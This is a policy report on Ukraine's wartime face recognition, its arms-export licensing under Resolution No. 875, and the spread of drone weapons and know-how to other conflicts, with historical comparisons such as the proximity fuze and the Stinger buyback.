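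Ukraine's 2010 data protection law bans the processing of biometric data, such as face measurements, with exceptions that include data people have made public themselves. Liudva thinks this could allow the use of Clearview. The exception fits a profile picture that a soldier posted fairly well, but not a photograph that a friend posted. In March 2022 parliament also gave the police new powers over databases that include digital face images, and let the interior ministry, which the police belong to, decide how long to keep the data.

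In a 2026 study of the law on biometric data, the research service of Ukraine's parliament found no single rule limiting the purposes for which the data can be used, no clear list of bodies with access, no common rules on deletion and no specialised independent oversight. Nothing regulates automatic face recognition in public places. The war may justify watching more people than usual, but it is hard to see why it would require keeping their data without a deletion date.

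Ukraine's EU candidacy puts pressure on it to fill these gaps. Practice Source's *List of EU requirements for Ukraine’s accession* (2026) includes a data protection law in line with EU rules, and officials expect Ukraine to meet such conditions even if accession is accelerated. Parliament passed draft law No. 8153 on personal data at first reading in November 2024, according to World Law Group's *Ukraine Moving Toward GDPR-Size Penalties* (2025). But in June 2026, ZMINA's *Ukraine to establish new personal data protection agency* (2026) reported that experts were still revising it.

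Clearview itself may be the most awkward part of this process. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to build face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, which is how Clearview built its own. The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, which might cover a search for a Russian officer but would not cover a search for a drug dealer. Ukraine also depends on the company's survival. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview is contesting a British fine and arguing that an order to delete data could end its business.

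### The same cameras in Russia

A case from Moscow shows how police can use similar tools when they answer to nobody outside the government. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. Police found pictures of the journey online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him. Glukhin couldn't prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law didn't require them to record its use. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used it and found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia had already left the European Convention on Human Rights by the time of the ruling.

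In April 2023 Moscow's military commissar, Maxim Loktev, told the state news agency TASS that the same city cameras helped establish where conscripts were living. According to CEDEM, data from Moscow's cameras have also turned up for sale on the black market.

Ukraine has courts, an ombudsman and a press that can challenge the police, and its citizens can also appeal under the Convention. But the government needs soldiers and might like to silence some critics, and it could use the cameras to find a draft evader or a reporter in Kyiv as easily as the Russian authorities could in Moscow. CEDEM's *Ukraine’s Progress on the Path to EU Integration* (2025) cites the European Commission's 2024 report on Ukraine, which noted illegal surveillance of journalists and threats to enlist them.

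### Britain's wartime identity cards

Democracies have also kept wartime powers long after the fighting stopped. In September 1939 Britain registered its population and issued everyone with an identity card, for the stated purposes of conscription, security and rationing. By 1950, five years after the war, 39 government agencies were using the register and police routinely asked motorists for their cards.

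Clarence Willcock refused to show his identity card when a constable stopped his car in London in December 1950. He argued that the wartime emergency was over. In *Willcock v Muckle* (1951), the judges upheld his conviction because the National Registration Act 1939 remained in force until the government formally declared the emergency over for that Act, which it had not done. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, nevertheless criticised the police for using a wartime law for routine checks in peacetime. The government abolished the cards in February 1952.

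Keeping the cards required no plot, because each agency that consulted the register found it useful and it would continue unless somebody acted to end it. Juan Espindola, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, made a similar prediction about Ukraine, telling Bergengruen that even after the invasion ends, "there will always be the threat".

### Choosing the limits

Parliament could give each surveillance power a fixed expiry date, so that it lapses unless members vote separately to renew it. Tying the powers to martial law would be a weaker limit, because members would not vote to end martial law during an invasion just to shut down a camera system.

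A purpose limit would list the permitted uses, such as identifying the dead, finding abducted children and investigating war crimes, and exclude administrative offences. The list has to be narrow. The purposes in draft law No. 11031 of February 2024, which would create a national video monitoring system, are broad enough to cover almost any search. The draft allows monitoring of individuals in the interests of security, "economic well-being, and human rights", according to Centre UA's *Draft bill # 11031 of February 20, 2024*.

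Clearview's intake form already supplies part of a log, but an officer who wants to look up a neighbour can type in the number of a real case. To catch this, inspectors would have to compare a sample of searches with the case files. Checking one per cent of 350,000 searches, or 3,500, at 15 minutes each would take one inspector about five months, which is little work for a service with 1,500 users.

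Before an arrest, a second check should rely on something other than the face. The software picks out the people who look most alike, so a colleague who compares the two photographs will often confirm a wrong match. Clearview's trainers taught Ukrainian officers to look for matching tattoos. Fingerprints, documents or phone records would also do. In the crowd example, a check that wrongly confirmed one false flag in 100 would leave about one innocent person still flagged along with the five suspects. The check would take time, and a real infiltrator might slip away. Police could hold the person briefly while they check, as long as the match alone never justifies an arrest.

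Deletion dates need to differ, because war crimes trials may begin decades from now. These periods are illustrative:

| Record | Reason to keep it | Possible deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's photograph, no match | None once the traveller has passed | 24 hours |
| Match that a second check disproved | Finding the cause of the error | One year, for inspectors only |
| Match in a war crimes case | Evidence for trial and appeal | End of proceedings |
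| Log of searches | Detecting misuse | Five years |

Clearview runs as a cloud service, so these deadlines would have to bind the company as well as the agencies. Ukraine has little leverage over a supplier it doesn't pay, but Clearview values the publicity and might accept the deadlines.

An independent body has to enforce these limits. The ombudsman now supervises data protection, and received 2,254 complaints about privacy in 2025, according to ZMINA. The ombudsman's representative for information rights said this role was not a natural one for the office. The government plans for a new national commission to take over by the end of 2026, but in June the draft law to create it was still before parliament. Tetiana Avdieieva, a lawyer at Digital Security Lab Ukraine, doubts that the country can easily find enough experts to staff it. Complaints alone will not show the commission where to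 look, because most people never learn that an officer searched for their face. Its inspectors would need security clearance and the right to open the logs unannounced, including those of the security service.

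## Licensing exports during the war

Inspectors can examine a Ukrainian agency's logs, but not those of a foreign army that has bought Ukrainian drones or software. An exporting country has the most influence before delivery, when it can still refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. Ukraine has used its licences mainly to keep weapons for its own soldiers and away from Russia.

### From withholding weapons to selling them

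The simplest argument against wartime exports is that a drone sold abroad can't help a Ukrainian soldier. *The Red Tape of Ukraine’s Semi-Open Arms Exports* (Matviienko, 2026) reports that opponents also feared donors would ask why a country with weapons to sell needed aid.

Ukraine never formally banned exports after the full-scale invasion. A commission under the National Security and Defence Council had to approve each sale, and it either did not meet or rejected every application. The few exports that went through were mostly components for weapons that Ukraine had delivered earlier. A government can halt and resume exports this way without changing any law, but manufacturers then have no rule to challenge.

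By 2025 factories could make far more than the state could buy. OSW's *Exports under special supervision*, an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, cites ministry figures of about $50 billion in production capacity for 2026 and at most $13 billion in state purchases, about a quarter of that capacity. Exporters argued that foreign customers could pay to use the idle factory capacity. In an October 2025 survey, 51 per cent of manufacturers were considering moving production abroad. They cited security (89 per cent) more often than export restrictions (61 per cent), so export licences alone would not keep them all in the country.

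Exports also offered Kyiv influence. The war in Iran increased the Gulf states' interest in Ukrainian defences against drones, and OSW writes that Kyiv hoped to choose its partners based on their support against Russia.

President Zelensky changed his position on arms exports within months. In spring 2025 he was still suggesting that they would come "after the war", according to Mezha's *Companies want to open arms exports, the state is against it*. In September he promised controlled exports to help pay for drones at the front. Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine launches controlled arms exports* records that he approved the commission's members on 10 February 2026 and that it met for the first time in more than eight months. The commission approved most of 40 applications that month, according to Kohanets's *Ukraine Could Export Billions in Military Goods in 2026*.

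At the end of April, Zelensky announced that exports would go through Drone Deals, agreements with partner states to make, supply or jointly develop drones and other defence technology. Vakulina's *Ukraine says it will open arms exports with 'Drone Deals'* reports that the deals also cover software and Ukrainian expertise, and that Zelensky reserved them for countries that had supported Ukraine. Each agreement lasts ten years, according to *Drone Deal* by Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council.

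Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine introduces a special mechanism for arms exports* reports nine Drone Deals as of 8 July 2026. The partners are Azerbaijan, three Gulf states (Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) and five EU members (Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and the Netherlands). About 20 more states were negotiating, so the number has probably grown. The Gulf states and Azerbaijan have kept trading with Russia throughout the war, which suggests that Ukraine applies the condition of past support loosely. The United States signed only a statement of intent in July, which covers exporting Ukrainian combat drones for testing and possibly making them jointly, according to Raufoglu's *US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation*.

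### The procedure under Resolution No. 875

On 1 July 2026 the Cabinet adopted Resolution No. 875, which speeds up licensing for sales to Drone Deal states during martial law and for six months afterwards. The time limit for a decision falls from 90 days to 30, according to the Security Council's announcement, *В Україні запроваджено Fast Track для експорту окремих категорій військової продукції* ("Ukraine introduces a fast track for exporting certain categories of military products"). Most applications also no longer need the commission's approval.

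Before a company can export a product, the Defence Ministry must have codified it or adopted it into service, unless the export is of technology. Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, qualify if they can help to develop, make or operate such weapons. Since manufacturers can now approve their own specifications, a foreign buyer can infer little from codification about whether the software recognises targets reliably. The ministry also updates a list of critical goods every quarter and can block the export of anything on it.

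A fast-track export contract must be worth at least 15 million hryvnias (about $335,000), unless it is for components. Laichter (2026), in *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper*, reports that a Ukrainian unit agreed in June to buy FPV drones for about $513 each. At that price, the minimum order is about 650 drones. Smaller orders go through the slower general procedure, so a foreign army that wants 20 drones for a trial may wait longer than one that orders 1,000 without testing them.

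The destination normally has to be on a list that the Foreign Ministry revises every quarter. The Defence Ministry and the security services advise on the revisions, and the commission has to agree to them. A sale to any other country is possible, but the commission must review it.

Officials then check the importer, the end user and any intermediary. According to *The Government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, none of these parties may be under sanctions, have links to terrorism or be under Russian control. They also may not have Russian citizens among their owners or managers, or hold shares in a Russian company.

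The importing state must also give guarantees, so a company can pass every check and still lose the purchase because its government won't sign. CMS's *Ukraine* (2026) describes four main promises:

- The recipient may use Ukrainian technology but does not own it.
- Nobody may re-export the goods or technology without Ukraine's written approval.
- A foreign factory may make only the agreed quantity.
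- Ukraine receives information about any improvements, including changes to software.

The State Service for Export Control has 30 days to decide after receiving a complete application. It may refuse if a Ukrainian state customer intends to buy the product, unless the manufacturer guarantees to supply Ukraine as well. After such a refusal, the state customer has 30 days to arrange a contract. If it doesn't arrange one, the manufacturer can reapply, and the state can't refuse again for the same reason.

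Even after the service has issued a permit, the state may suspend it if the exporter neglects its Ukrainian contracts, misses payments, or makes something that a Ukrainian customer now wants. It may cancel the permit over false information, a broken guarantee or a risk of unauthorised re-export.

Other export routes remain open. According to Matviienko, a manufacturer can seek its own authority from the Cabinet, which takes at least six months, or sell through a state exporter, which takes one or two months. Companies in Defence City, a special tax and regulatory regime for arms makers, can get a preliminary permit in 15 days, though the commission still reviews their exports. The U.S.-Ukraine Business Council's *Simplified Export Permits for Military and Dual-Use Goods Introduced in Ukraine* (2026) describes another 15-day route for transfers under international treaties, for which the state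 does most of the scrutiny when it approves the treaty. Any new condition, such as a limit on autonomy, would have to apply to all these routes, because exporters would otherwise choose one without it.

### When silence counts as approval

The Defence Ministry has 20 days to comment on an export of goods and 10 on an export of technology. The domestic security service and the two intelligence services have 15 days. If any of them misses its deadline, the law treats its silence as approval, according to Chambers and Partners' *New procedure for the export of weapons and defence technologies*. The export control service must still issue the permit, but it may do so without hearing from the bodies that know most about Russian front companies.

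The rule addresses a problem with the old system, under which an unanswered application counted as refused and one idle office could stop every sale in the country. The deadlines also make it harder for an official to stall an application until the company pays a bribe.

But a busy office may fail to answer because nobody has read the file. Suppose 40 applications arrive together, as many as the commission handled in February, and each takes an intelligence analyst two working days. Fifteen calendar days contain about 11 working days, so four analysts can finish 22 applications. The other 18 go through unchecked. The analysts would probably start with the applications that look suspicious, so they could miss a well-disguised front company.

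The shorter deadline for technology is hard to justify on security grounds. If Ukraine discovers a bad buyer after sending 1,000 drones, the buyer has only those drones, but a buyer that has received the design and software can keep producing more. A sensible change would keep silent approval for ordinary goods going to close allies and require a written answer for technology, targeting software and anything that can select targets by itself.

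An objection sends the application to the commission. The commission stopped work for just over a month in summer 2026 after the Security Council's leadership changed, according to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026) ("What is happening with the Drone Deal and when will the fast track start working"). An objection during that time would have meant an open-ended delay, which could make officials reluctant to raise doubts about a sale that the president's office wanted.

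Control also weakens after delivery. Ukraine (2024), in its reply to a questionnaire from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), says that a licence can allow Ukrainian officials to inspect exported goods on site. They need the buyer's cooperation. If a foreign buyer passes drones on without permission and the Ukrainian supplier could not have known, the export control service holds that the buyer answers to the authorities of its own country. A guarantee therefore protects Ukraine only to the extent that the state that signed it is willing to enforce it. AmCham Ukraine's *Ukraine Introduces New Export Control Procedures* adds that it remains unclear how to request approval for a further transfer and whether finished products need the importing state's guarantees.

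### What Ukraine earns from a resale

A partner that makes goods with Ukrainian technology and wants to sell them to a third country must pay Ukraine 20 per cent of their value. That value is based on the price Ukraine's state customers pay for similar goods, not the price in the resale contract. If Ukrainian customers have bought nothing similar for six months, an expert or a valuer sets the value.

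Suppose a Ukrainian company licenses a foreign factory to make 10,000 FPV drones, and the factory later resells 1,000 of them for $4,500 each. Laichter reports that price for drones with similar specifications in a Pentagon programme; the Ukrainian price is $513.

| Payment | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for the technology | 20% × $513 × 10,000 | $1,026,000 |
| Permission to resell 1,000 drones | 20% × $513 × 1,000 | $102,600 |
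| The same resale, if the contract price counted | 20% × $4,500 × 1,000 | $900,000 |

The factory earns $4.5 million from the resale and pays about 2.3 per cent of that. More generally, if Ukraine pays *u* for a product and the third country pays *s*, the real rate is 20 × *u*/*s* per cent.

A low rate brings in little money, but it also gives the factory little reason to hide a resale. Hiding one would save only about $103 per drone and risk the factory's licence. The payment goes to the state budget, so officials don't profit directly from granting permission. But the payment doesn't make the third country a safer owner, so Ukraine has to judge that separately and be willing to refuse the money.

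### What the criteria protect

Resolution No. 875 protects Ukraine's supply of weapons and keeps its technology from Russia. The buyer checks listed by the Defence Ministry don't cover human rights, respect for the law of war or how much a weapon decides by itself, so a repressive police force with no Russian connections could pass all of them.

Ukraine's older export rules do little to fill the gap. Ukraine's reply to the OSCE lists the principles of its export policy and the grounds for refusing a licence. Neither list mentions human rights, though both mention Ukraine's international obligations. The new procedure also allows officials to cancel a permit if they see a risk of use contrary to those obligations. This gives a willing official a basis for stopping a sale to an army that attacks civilians, since the Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for their rules, but it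 does not require anyone to assess that risk.

The Arms Trade Treaty requires a member state to assess, before authorising an export, whether the buyer could use the weapons to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. It must refuse the export if the risk is overriding. Ukraine called itself a "signatory state" in 2024, meaning it had signed the treaty but not ratified it. A signatory should not undermine the treaty's purpose but does not yet have to carry out these assessments.

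The European Union's common rules on arms exports contain eight criteria. Member states must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression or serious violations of humanitarian law. Ukraine would have to apply these criteria if it joined the EU.

| Question about a sale | Resolution No. 875 | Arms Trade Treaty | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
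| Does Ukraine's army need the product? | Possible ground for refusal | No test | No test |
| Could it reach a forbidden user? | Checks and guarantees | States must assess the risk | States must assess the risk |
| Might the buyer violate the law of war? | No specific test | Refusal if the risk is overriding | Refusal if the risk is clear |
| Might the buyer use it for repression? | No specific test | Part of the human rights assessment | Refusal if the risk is clear |
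| Can it select targets by itself? | No test | No test | No test |

Neither the treaty nor the EU criteria set a limit on autonomy, so adopting them would only partly solve Ukraine's problem. An official assessing the risk of unlawful attacks could consider autonomy, but would need to know what the software does.

Surveillance equipment does not fit neatly into the categories. The EU has separate rules for exporting digital surveillance tools that a buyer may use for repression, while Ukraine's fast track covers dual-use goods based on how useful they are for weapons. LB.ua's *Five flaws in Ukraine's arms export decree* (2026) gives the example of thermal cameras, which can guide drones or help engineers inspect heating networks. They can also help police follow people at night, and an official who asks only about Russia and the front would have no reason to consider that use.

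The omission matters because Saudi Arabia, one of the buyers, led an air campaign in Yemen that killed thousands of civilians. Several European governments restricted arms sales to it for that reason. An assessment of this record would probably still allow Ukraine to sell interceptors that protect Saudi cities from Iranian drones. Selling attack drones with software that finds vehicles, or footage and models that help to find people, would raise much harder questions.

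Ukrainian officials could reply that a country fighting for its survival can't risk offending rich partners, who can buy from China or Turkey instead. That is a fair argument against investigating every sale at length, but much of the work could be done country by country, before any sale is proposed. The Foreign Ministry already reviews the country list every quarter, and it could decide at the same time which kinds of weapon each country may receive. The 30-day deadline would stay the same.

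### Updates, models and data as exports

Foreign armies want Ukraine's software as well as its drones. LB.ua quotes the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, telling senators that Ukraine's Delta system connects every drone, sensor and weapon in one network, and that the American system does not.

Export licences work best for products that don't change after export. Suppose a buyer receives drones that home in on a vehicle the pilot has picked. Three months later, the manufacturer sends an update that lets the drones find and attack vehicles without a pilot. The drones look the same and the buyer has paid nothing more, but it now has an autonomous weapon system that the licensing authority didn't consider when it granted the original licence.

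Ukraine's list of military goods matches that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states. Both lists include military software, so in principle an update of this kind probably needs a permit. But a manufacturer that updated its software monthly for nine countries would need 108 permits a year. If each took 30 days, buyers would always be about one version behind. A better permit would name the functions it covers, allow routine updates within them, and require a new decision when the software gains a new class of target or needs less human approval. Either change should also lead to a new legal review at home.

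Updates give the seller leverage over the buyer after delivery. Ukraine can stop a manufacturer from improving a drone it has already exported, even though cancelling the permit won't bring the drone back. In a war against a capable opponent, a drone that no longer receives updates may lose much of its value within months. Losing updates would matter far less to a government that uses drones against villagers who have no jammers.

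Trained models are harder to control than drones because copying them costs almost nothing. If a licence allows 1,000 drones, an inspector can count airframes and engines, but copying the guidance software onto another 1,000 drones leaves no such evidence in the factory. The licence would have to tie the model to particular devices or require the manufacturer to activate each copy, and even that may not stop a determined state.

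The duty to report improvements could help, though the government probably wrote it to recover useful technology. A partner that retrains a model has to tell Ukraine. If the report showed that the model had learned to recognise people as well as tanks, Ukraine would have a reason to review the permit. For this to work, the guarantees would need to require a list of target classes and test results, because a partner could otherwise describe the change as "improved recognition".

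A model trained on Ukrainian combat data retains what it learned when it leaves the country. When a foreign company takes such a model home, Ukraine should therefore apply both Resolution No. 310, which governs access to the data, and Resolution No. 875, which governs exports. Treating the transfer as an export would also serve Ukraine's own security, since Russian engineers who obtained the model could test which disguises defeat it.

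Advisers and trainers also transfer knowledge abroad. Drone Deals provide for Ukrainian soldiers to advise partner armies, while the fast track permits only the minimum instruction a buyer needs to use a product. LB.ua reports that the procedure does not cover operator training or maintenance by companies, though industry wants it to. If the government agrees, it should scrutinize teaching a foreign unit to choose targets as closely as selling it the drone.

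### Why the fast track has barely moved

Nobody had received a permit under Resolution No. 875 by 2 October, three months after the government adopted it. The export control service told Laichter in September that there were "no mechanisms or instruments" for applying the procedure. The lists of eligible countries and critical goods were unfinished, so manufacturers did not know what they could sell or to whom.

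The commission was still approving exports under the older procedure. On 1 July the export control service allowed F-Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, to send attack drones to the US military. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine clears its first-ever export of finished combat drones* describes this as the first such export. The permit was based on a decision by the commission, according to an Interfax-Ukraine report carried by For-UA, so it did not come through the fast track. The commission also approved a joint venture between Ukraine's Frontline Robotics and a German company, according to *Government expands arms export opportunities*. The venture's German factory mainly supplies drones to the Ukrainian front.

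Such cases are rare. The commission had made 80 decisions by mid-April, but in August Ihor Fedirko, head of a Ukrainian arms industry association, told LB.ua that private manufacturers had signed at most ten small export contracts since the previous October.

Manufacturers object most to the permit fee, which is 20 per cent of the value of finished products and 30 per cent of the value of components. For example, if a drone costs $100 to make and sells for $125, the manufacturer earns the 25 per cent profit that Ukraine allows on state contracts. The fee would be $25, which is the entire profit. To keep the same profit, the manufacturer would have to charge about $156.

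A 30 per cent fee would be harder on components. Anastasiia Mishkina, of the industry association Tech Force in UA, gave Laichter the example of a sensor that costs $120 to make in Ukraine and competes with a Chinese one that sells for $150. At that price, the Ukrainian manufacturer would keep $105 after the fee. It would need to charge more than $171 to avoid a loss.

For drones, however, the burden depends on how officials calculate value. Chambers and Partners writes that officials use Ukrainian procurement prices, while Sayenko Kharenko considers this unclear for ordinary exports. If procurement prices apply, a company that sells a drone abroad for $4,500 would pay about $103 if its procurement price is $513, and the complaint would be much weaker.

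The timing of the fee is a more serious problem for honest licensing. A company pays when it applies and gets no refund if it is refused. On a contract worth $1 million, it could lose $200,000 as well as the sale. That gives the company a strong reason to bribe an official, and lets a dishonest official threaten it with refusal. Fedirko's association proposes refunds or payment in two stages, either of which would reduce the temptation without weakening any check on the buyer.

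Ihor Fomenko, who leads an employers' group of more than 700 defence companies, wants fees of 5 to 7 per cent for drones and jamming equipment, payable after the company has fulfilled the contract. In an interview reported by UNN, he also asked the government to replace the list of permitted countries with a list of banned ones, so that companies would not lose markets in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The fee proposal is reasonable, but changing the list would be risky because weapons could then go quickly to any country that Ukraine had not yet thought to ban, and in many cases Ukraine knows little about how the country would use them or guard them against resale.

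Industry also wants the state to name a quantity, a date and a source of money before it blocks an export to reserve the product for the army. Oleksandr Syrskyi, the former commander-in-chief, told LB.ua that supplies in the first half of 2026 met only 15 to 20 per cent of the army's requirements. But blocking a sale does not help soldiers if the ministry has no money to buy the product.

Corruption was a concern well before the resolution. In December 2025, Euromaidan Press' *A Soviet-era maze threatens Ukraine's $2bn defense opportunity* called the existing system "riddled with corruption risks". *Ukraine's wartime arms exports*, by NAKO, a Ukrainian group that monitors corruption in defence, explains that companies used to need a permit even to negotiate, and getting one could take up to a year. Officials could then refuse the sale simply by calling it contrary to national security. The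 new rules abolish the negotiation permit and require officials to give specific reasons for a refusal.

Officials can still favour some companies. OSW warns that limiting exports to firms included in agreements between governments could concentrate the market in businesses with links to the authorities. A quarterly critical goods list could have the same effect if it included a rival's best product. Ukraine does not publish the names of licensed manufacturers, with good reason, since Russia bombs arms factories. It could still publish, after a delay, the number of permits by country and type of weapon, the reasons for refusals, and how many approvals were granted by default because an office did not reply.

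## Slowing the spread of weapons and know-how

An export licence controls only the goods somebody applies to export. Weapons and the knowledge behind them also spread when an enemy captures a drone, a reseller ships a computer to the wrong country, a developer publishes software or a trained pilot goes home. During the Second World War, the Allies tried to keep one invention away from places where the enemy could capture it. After the Soviet war in Afghanistan, the United States tried to buy back Stinger missiles it had given to Afghan fighters.

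### The fuze kept away from land battles

The proximity fuze sets off a shell when a small radio inside it detects a target nearby, so gunners no longer need a direct hit or a perfectly timed explosion. American scientists began work on it in August 1940, and the cruiser *Helena* first used it in combat on 5 January 1943, according to Francis's *Shells hunt targets by radio*, a magazine article from about 1945. In one year, the US Navy credited the fuze with 51 per cent of the aircraft that its five-inch guns shot down, although those guns fired three times as many shells with ordinary time fuzes. Each shell with a proximity fuze therefore shot down about three times as many aircraft, on average, as one with a time fuze.

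Commanders of the US Army Air Forces feared that the enemy would copy the proximity fuze and turn it on Allied bombers. As Allen explains, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed American and British strategy, therefore banned its use wherever the enemy could recover one. Ships could fire it because duds sank. From June 1944, gunners in England also used it against V-1 flying bombs, and Citizendium's *Proximity fuze* puts the gunners' success rate at about 79 per cent. The Allies lifted the restriction for land battles in Europe only when Germany attacked in the Ardennes in December 1944.

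The delay kept the fuze from German scientists, who had worked on the idea for at least ten years and given up, according to captured documents that Francis cites. It also hid the fuze's vulnerability to jamming. WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo* describes how an engineer named Salisbury took two weeks to build a jammer that set the fuzes off about 4,000 feet from their targets instead of 40. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, kept this discovery even more secret than the fuze because he believed the military would never use a fuze so easy to defeat. His secrecy also kept commanders from knowing how much they risked by relying on the fuze.

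The delay left Allied soldiers to fight without the shell for six months after the Normandy landings. NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* explains that it was particularly effective against troops in trenches because it exploded above them. Francis reports that 60 such shells killed 702 men crossing a river in rubber boats. A wartime magazine probably picked its most striking example, and nobody knows how many Allied lives an earlier release would have saved.

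A captured weapon helps the enemy only if the war outlasts the time needed to copy it. The Americans took 29 months to bring the fuze from first research to first combat. If Germany had recovered a dud in June 1944 and copied it in half that time, the German fuze would have been ready in late August 1945, more than three months after Germany surrendered. In hindsight, the Allies could probably have released the fuze for use in Normandy. But in June 1944 they did not know when the war would end, and a German copy would have threatened their thousands of bombers. They were also lucky in the Ardennes, where the Germans overran a dump containing thousands of shells with the fuze and the Americans recovered it intact.

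Ukraine could apply the same geographical rule to its interceptors, which mostly come down on ground it holds. It can't do so with the FPV drones it sends at the enemy, about 200,000 a month. If only one in 100 landed intact on the Russian side, Russian engineers would get 2,000 samples every month.

### Buying back the Stinger

In the 1980s the CIA gave Afghan fighters the Stinger, an anti-aircraft missile that one person can fire from the shoulder. Washington Monthly (2021) calls its effect on Soviet aircraft devastating, while the historian Leonard Leshuk, quoted by Rare Historical Photos, argues that Moscow had decided to withdraw before the missiles arrived. The United States stopped supplying them in 1988, after reports that fighters were selling them to Iran.

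In 1990 Washington launched a $55 million programme to buy back about 300 missiles, or about $183,300 each. By 1996 about 600 missiles, twice as many as the programme had aimed to buy, were still unaccounted for, and some had turned up in Croatia, Iran, Sri Lanka, Qatar and North Korea.

The offer also gave owners a reason to wait. A person involved in the deals told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that a Stinger sold for $65,000 in the early 1990s, including the middleman's commission, and $120,000 after the attacks of September 2001. More than 200 were still missing then. Specialists who spoke to RFE/RL thought the remaining missiles were probably too old to work, so their age may have helped end the danger as much as the payments did.

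Buybacks make most sense for weapons whose holders cannot make more. If a government offered $500 for every stray FPV drone, people would soon assemble drones to sell to it. Most of the useful measures for cheap drones therefore have to be taken while the army still has them.

### Copies, chips and published software

CSIS, relying largely on its interviews, reports that an adversary can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to reproduce. This fits the Zaporizhzhia case, where Ukrainian specialists could read the Russian drone's computer because it was unencrypted. Encryption mainly protects the training that Ukraine has added from its own combat footage. Russian soldiers can still see what a drone does, and Russian developers can download the same open-source vision software that Ukrainian developers start from.

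The same wreck shows how little sanctions can do about small commercial parts. The drone carried an Nvidia computer that the company does not sell in Russia but that buyers can find on resale markets, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Sanctions can still raise the price. Suppose a $250 computer costs twice as much through a smuggler. The extra $250 raises the cost of a $500 FPV drone by half, but that of a $30,000 long-range drone by less than 1 per cent. Such sanctions therefore do more to hinder mass production of cheap guided drones than production of a few experimental ones.

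China's ban on selling key drone components to Ukraine hurts because China dominates the market for these parts, but it has also given Ukrainian companies a reason to make their own. Molloy gives the example of the Shmavik, a Ukrainian replacement for the popular Chinese Mavic drone. Once a buyer has built an alternative, the supplier that restricted exports loses some of its influence, and the world has another source of drones.

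Published software is the hardest to recall, since anyone may already have a copy. A government can at least keep its own trained models and test results private. Combat videos spread knowledge too. GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026), an article from a research network on extremism and technology, describes how footage and tactical analysis from Ukraine circulate online, where Mexican cartels can study them. Units could delay releasing their footage and cut the parts that teach technique, though many rely on such videos to raise donations.

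| Route | What a government can do | Cost to the war effort | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured weapons | Encrypt software, and use the newest versions over friendly ground first | Slower repairs, and a wait for front-line units | Enemy decoys suddenly fit a new version |
| Copied designs | Give each supplier only the part of the design it needs | Fewer factories can replace one that is bombed | Near-identical products in enemy wrecks |
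| Commercial parts | Trace serial numbers and penalise resellers | The same checks delay Ukraine's own makers | Recently made parts in enemy wrecks |
| Published software and footage | Keep trained models private and delay videos | Less outside help and fewer donations | Armed groups train with the material |
| Skilled people | Screen foreign recruits and restrict advanced courses | Fewer recruits and slower training | Former trainees appear in police cases abroad |

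### How the methods reached other conflicts

Mexican criminals were arming drones before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war cannot have started the practice. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* cites defence ministry figures of 5 attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The steepest percentage rise came in 2021, before the invasion. The war's influence is easier to see in newer methods. In April 2025 a video appeared to show a Mexican cartel using an FPV drone as a weapon for the first time, although the attack failed.

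Counts for Latin America vary widely. Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* cites about 670 armed-drone events since 2018 in the records of ACLED, an organisation that monitors conflicts. More than 72 per cent of them happened after the start of 2025, which leaves fewer than 190 for 2018 to 2024. But the Mexican ministry's figures alone total 605 by mid-2023, so part of the recent rise in ACLED's count may reflect better reporting.

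Attacks in Colombia rose sharply from 2023 to 2025, but the reported totals differ. The Guardian (2026) reports that ACLED recorded 1 attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 0, 61 and 333. Ynet's *Colombian cartels send recruits to Ukraine to master killer drones* (2026) attributes a lower total to the ministry of 264 attacks across 2024 and 2025, with 15 soldiers killed and 153 wounded.

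Some groups have tried to learn at the front. Ynet quotes an officer at Ukraine's recruitment centre for foreigners, who said the army had found Colombians with links to criminal organisations and sent them home. *Crime by Drone* (Ginn and Goodwin, 2025) mentions reports of a Mexican cartel member who joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. Nobody has published a reliable total. Life.ru reported in October 2026 that Russia's foreign intelligence service claims at least 80 cartel fighters trained in Ukraine's forces, but Russia has an obvious interest in saying so. War on the Rocks repeats a similar allegation that Russia trained armed groups in Colombia.

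*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026), the best regional study, analyses 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in West Africa between September 2023 and July 2026. Early attackers dropped improvised bombs from commercial drones. By June 2025 the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg rebel group in Mali, was flying FPV drones with anti-tank warheads at Russian troops, and it has had fibre-optic drones since July 2025. The time it takes one group to adopt another's methods has fallen to as little as two months.

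Mali and Russia accuse Ukraine of a role in the rebels' recent attacks. An article reposted by Pan-African News Wire (2026) treats the fibre-optic drones as evidence of Ukrainian influence, but finds no evidence that Ukraine helped the FLA's jihadist allies. The drones are weak evidence on their own, since both sides in Ukraine and groups elsewhere use them. If a government does train a foreign armed group, screening recruits and tracing parts will not stop the know-how from spreading.

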